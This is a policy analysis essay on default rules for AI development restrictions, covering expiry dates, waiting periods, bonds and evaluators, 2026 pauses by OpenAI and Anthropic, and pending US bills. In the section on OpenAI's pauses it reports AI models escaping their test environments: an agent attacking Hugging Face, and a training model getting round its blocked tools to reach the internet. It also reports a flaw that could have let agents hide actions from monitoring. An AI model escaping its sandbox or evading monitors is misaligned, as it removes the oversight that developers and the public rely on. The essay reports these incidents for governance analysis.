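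An expiry date can also end a rule without anyone deciding to end it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Section 702, a US foreign surveillance law, lapsed on 12 June after Congress repeatedly deadlocked over renewing it. Despite the lapse, the intelligence agencies expected to continue surveillance under existing certifications until March 2027.

US drug law sets different defaults for testing a drug and selling it. A company may begin human trials 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, and the agency can still stop the trials later. The company may not sell the drug, which would expose many more people, until the agency approves it. Staged scaling of AI could follow the same pattern, with small steps allowed unless a regulator objects and large ones barred until it approves them.

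Whether a restriction continues or expires by default also affects who wants the evidence. A developer has a reason to pay for tests if the restriction continues by default, but may gain more from letting the tests run late if it is about to expire.

### Comparing the devices

| Device | Who can change the outcome | If nobody acts | Mistake it prevents | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
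| Expiry date | Legislators, who can renew on any grounds | The restriction ends | Keeping a limit after the reason for it has gone | Release because of a deadlock or a slow study |
| Continuation by default | Whoever has the power to lift it, usually on evidence from the developer | The restriction stays | Release through neglect | A permanent ban that nobody chose |
| Waiting period | An agency, if it can extend the wait | Work goes ahead on the set date | Release before anyone has examined the system | Release on schedule with the tests unfinished |
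| Independent agency | Its officials, on the evidence a statute names | The statute decides | Relaxing a limit to win an election | Excessive caution, or decisions that favour the industry |
| Legislative supermajority | A large majority, on any grounds | The existing rule stays | Reversal by a narrow or temporary majority | Ignoring strong evidence |
| Financial bond | The company, which can break the limit and forfeit its deposit | The company gets its money back | Abandoning a promise because doing so is cheap | Paying to go ahead with something dangerous |
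| Outside evaluator | Usually somebody else, after reading the evaluator's report | Depends on whether work needs the report | A company judging its own evidence | Leniency from evaluators who need the company's money or access |

The length of a waiting period may depend more on politics than on how long testing takes. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly included a 90-day review, which the administration shelved after lobbying from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026).

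An agency that can act on any grounds is quick but hard to check. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. It rescinded the controls within weeks but, as Lau and colleagues note, reserved the right to reconsider. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. Commerce also lacks the independence of a central bank, because the president can dismiss its secretary at will.

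Requiring legislative approval can stop officials from tightening a rule as well as relaxing it. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require testing of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. This would prevent a secretary from exempting a favoured company without Congress's approval. But if better training methods made smaller models dangerous, those models would stay outside the rule until Congress acted.

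Like the penalties in the models of escape clauses, a bond has to cost a company more than it would gain by breaking the restriction in ordinary times. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion in late November, according to Scripps News. A House discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would fine companies up to $1 million a day for noncompliance. Ninety days at the maximum fine would cost Anthropic $90 million, or about 0.007% of its value. A bond large enough to deter it might have to be billions of dollars, which a smaller competitor could not raise.

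### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but have much the same access to a company as its employees. Amodei proposed in September that all frontier developers should have them. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff such access, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

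These evaluators make it harder for a company to misrepresent its evidence, but they cannot stop a training run. Giving them that power would raise the question of how many people should have to agree before work resumes.

In the running example, suppose an agency and an evaluator each run their own test, with independent errors, and work resumes only if both tests clear the technology. The policy is then worth

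0.8 × 0.95² × 10 − 0.2 × 0.10² × 100 = 7.22 − 0.20 = 7.02,

compared with 5.6 for one reviewer. Adding a third reviewer lowers the value to 6.84, because it blocks more safe technologies and there are few false clearances left to prevent. If approval from either of two reviewers is enough, the value falls to 4.2, just as it does when a developer may retake a failed test once.

The second approval may add little except delay if the evaluator and the agency both rely on the same company data.

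### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026 an AI agent based on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks, while OpenAI strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring.

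OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced "more evidence of alignment". It also kept much of the work on Astra, its next major model, suspended. OpenAI had determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that the company's own rules therefore required stronger safeguards before development could resume.

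OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence, and the new security standards caused significant costs and delays. This counts against the worry that companies will always avoid declaring a threshold crossed if the consequences are costly. But OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, so it would have been difficult to claim that they lacked dangerous hacking abilities.

The rule still left OpenAI some discretion over when to restart. The 2025 version of the company's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of developing such a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what is sufficient, company leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

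On 20 September another research model got out onto the internet. Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes how the model, which was in training, had to identify a person from public information. When its search tools failed, it found a way to connect through the system that looks up web addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

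An employee saw the alert within three minutes. The system should have stopped the run automatically but did not, and it was unclear whether staff should stop it by hand, so the run continued for two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause any activity that triggered a serious alert if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A written default offers little protection if people do not know they are supposed to carry it out.

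OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Origo reports more specifically that OpenAI had to be satisfied that it had closed the gap and that further tests revealed no similar problem. It would begin a new run with extra safety changes rather than restart the one that had gone wrong.

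During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that offered some route to the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, decided for itself that this was enough, and resumed training on 1 October. That may have been sensible, since a search that finds and removes faults is more useful than one that finds nothing. But an outside reviewer might first have asked for another round of attacks that found no new faults.

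OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, so nobody outside the company could object in time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in a separate review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

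OpenAI kept one restriction after the pause ended. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and will continue to do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company did not describe those safeguards.

OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. At each stage, the model stays restricted by default until it passes, but OpenAI still decides whether it has passed.

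### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic disclosed several restrictions on its own work, which differ in what happens if the company does nothing.

Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model, the early stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. It is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security projects and to set up computers that better protect its models from theft. No incident caused the delay. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The January date works like an expiry date, because training will start then unless Anthropic decides to wait longer.

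Anthropic also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The company decides when it has improved enough to resume. The Business Times reports that Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research on future models, except for safety work. The wait gives staff time to study the model, but it ends on schedule if they find nothing or have not finished looking.

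| Restriction | What should end it | If the company makes no decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, August | More evidence of alignment | The run stays on hold |
| OpenAI's training pause, September | The gap closed and further tests passed | The pause continues |
| OpenAI's ban on live internet access in training | Better safeguards | The ban continues |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The January date, if safety and security progress is satisfactory | Training starts |
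| Anthropic's halt on general release | Better detection of misuse | New models stay unreleased |
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps with research | 14 days | The model joins the research |

In every case the company could lift the restriction by itself, even early. The restrictions put the companies at a disadvantage, which is some evidence that the companies meant them. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. But Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, so the people who decide in January whether to extend the delay will also answer to new shareholders.

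Senator Adam Schiff, the sponsor of one of the new bills, doubts that this kind of restraint can last. At a technology summit in October, he said the industry faces "too much of a collective action problem", in which any company that puts safety first risks falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Trump prefers voluntary commitments and has described an agreement with the companies as "morally binding". But in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

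### A legal waiting period

Amodei has proposed lengthening Anthropic's 14-day wait to 60 to 90 days and applying it to every frontier developer. During that time, a company could not use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The delay would give researchers more time for safety tests and security work, and a qualified agency could extend it (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026).

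The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If developing the next model takes T days with the current model's help, and the wait is w days, AI can go through at most 365/(T + w) generations of self-improvement a year:

| Time to develop the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
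|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 3.8 |

The wait therefore restricts development most when AI is improving fastest. However good the models became at research, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and the 14-day wait up to 26. Neither wait limits how much more capable each generation may be than the last, so a company could respond by making fewer, larger advances.

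The exemption for safety work could also weaken the rule. The AI Futures Project expects most AI research to improve both safety and capabilities, so someone outside the company would have to check how it uses the model during the wait.

The wait would be a fixed rule if the agency could not extend it. The power to extend it would let the agency respond to bad results, but also renew the wait until it became a ban. Congress could guard against this by requiring the agency to publish the finding behind each extension and letting a court review it. Unlike an adaptive speed limit, the minimum wait could not be loosened in response to good evidence, because the proposal mentions only longer waits.

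Amodei's plan would also give the government power to block unsafe models. A regulator would set capability thresholds, and companies that reached them would have to meet safety requirements before developing their models further. That would prevent a company from changing a threshold as it approached it, or from dropping the consequence of reaching it, as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

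### Would the regulator be the weak point?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam also argues that only companies with large legal teams could comply, so incumbents would write the rules and shut everyone else out.

The objection about officials is serious. All three of the main bills in Congress would place the new regulator in the Commerce Department, under a president who has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A later administration could be just as determined to stop AI. The regulator could therefore lift restrictions too early or keep them too long, and the bills would do little to protect it from the president.

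An earlier draft bill that Anthropic supported gave the final decision to a judge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an evaluator would have 72 hours to report a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would then take the evidence to a federal court, which would decide whether to halt the model's release. This would protect companies from an arbitrary halt, but the evaluator, the department and the court would all have to act. If each acted when it should 90% of the time, a necessary halt would happen only 73% of the time.

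Amodei's newer proposal has a different safeguard. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should be a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply. If federal officials lifted a restriction too soon, a state could keep its own. This would make it less likely that restrictions are lifted too soon, but more likely that they last too long, since a developer might need to satisfy several governments.

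The argument about incumbents is strongest for rules with fixed costs, such as audits, which burden small companies more. Legislators can reduce that burden by exempting small developers, and the June discussion draft applied its binding requirements only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A waiting period, by contrast, mainly holds back whoever has just built the most capable model. It would shorten the leader's advantage, although a new company that took the lead would face the same wait.

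*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and said that otherwise their call for regulation was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Both companies have since accepted some disadvantage by delaying models, which makes that motive less likely. The delays don't settle the dispute about the law, though, because a sincere proposal can still protect incumbents.

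Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Their ban would keep regulators from releasing a dangerous system by mistake, but only Congress could change the ban if researchers later found a way to control such a system.

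### Three bills in Congress

Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, none of them law. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would all let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
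|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a company needs before release | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Government approval | Models that meet government safety standards |
| How the government can stop a model | By blocking it | By refusing approval or blocking it | The commerce secretary can block release |
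| Limits on the speed of development | No direct power | No direct power | The government can require limits on growth in capabilities or in the resources used |

Under MONITOR, a model stays unreleased if the regulator does nothing. This prevents release through neglect, but a slow or understaffed regulator could hold up safe models. FRONTIER leaves more to the companies unless the government steps in, so unsafe models are more likely to be released. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the original July version let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development only if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials would have struggled to meet that standard with inconclusive evidence, which is usually all they have when they consider a precautionary restriction.

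SAFE comes closest to Amodei's proposal. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would also have models tested before companies used them internally, which matters because a model can help build its successor without being released to the public.

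The commerce secretary could halt a model in an emergency almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. That is six to nine times as long as the wait Amodei proposes. Until then, the government would lack most of the testing system meant to help it decide when to order a halt.

Any of these bills would be hard to pass and, once passed, hard to repeal. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats from January. Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in both chambers, so Democrats would need dozens of Republicans to join them. Once a restriction was law, Congress would need the same two-thirds majorities to lift it if the president wanted to keep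 it.

Legislators can put the procedure in the statute and let an agency set the levels, so that Congress doesn't have to act each time the evidence changes. They can also set an expiry date. The June discussion draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years, unless Congress renewed the provision (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That expiry date was a safeguard against the freeze on state laws outlasting its purpose. The same clause in a safety restriction would have the opposite effect, releasing developers from the restriction unless Congress renewed it.

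### What California requires

California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) regulates how AI companies change their safety policies. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their justification within 30 days.

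OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote partly to comply with SB 53, states that the company will update it as its processes and legal requirements change. The company does not need permission or new evidence that the danger has fallen to change the framework, and it could cite competition as its justification.

The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A company that expects to miss one of its requirements can avoid the penalty by changing the requirement first. Companies also have a reason to write vague requirements, which are harder to break. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account, so their contents matter more than before.

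SB 53 makes it harder for companies to abandon a safeguard secretly, but they can still do so openly. Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped its commitment to pause, so a duty to explain would not have prevented the change. Requiring companies to announce any weakening 90 days before it took effect would do more, because regulators and other developers could respond while the old safeguards were still in place. Companies could still strengthen their safeguards immediately.
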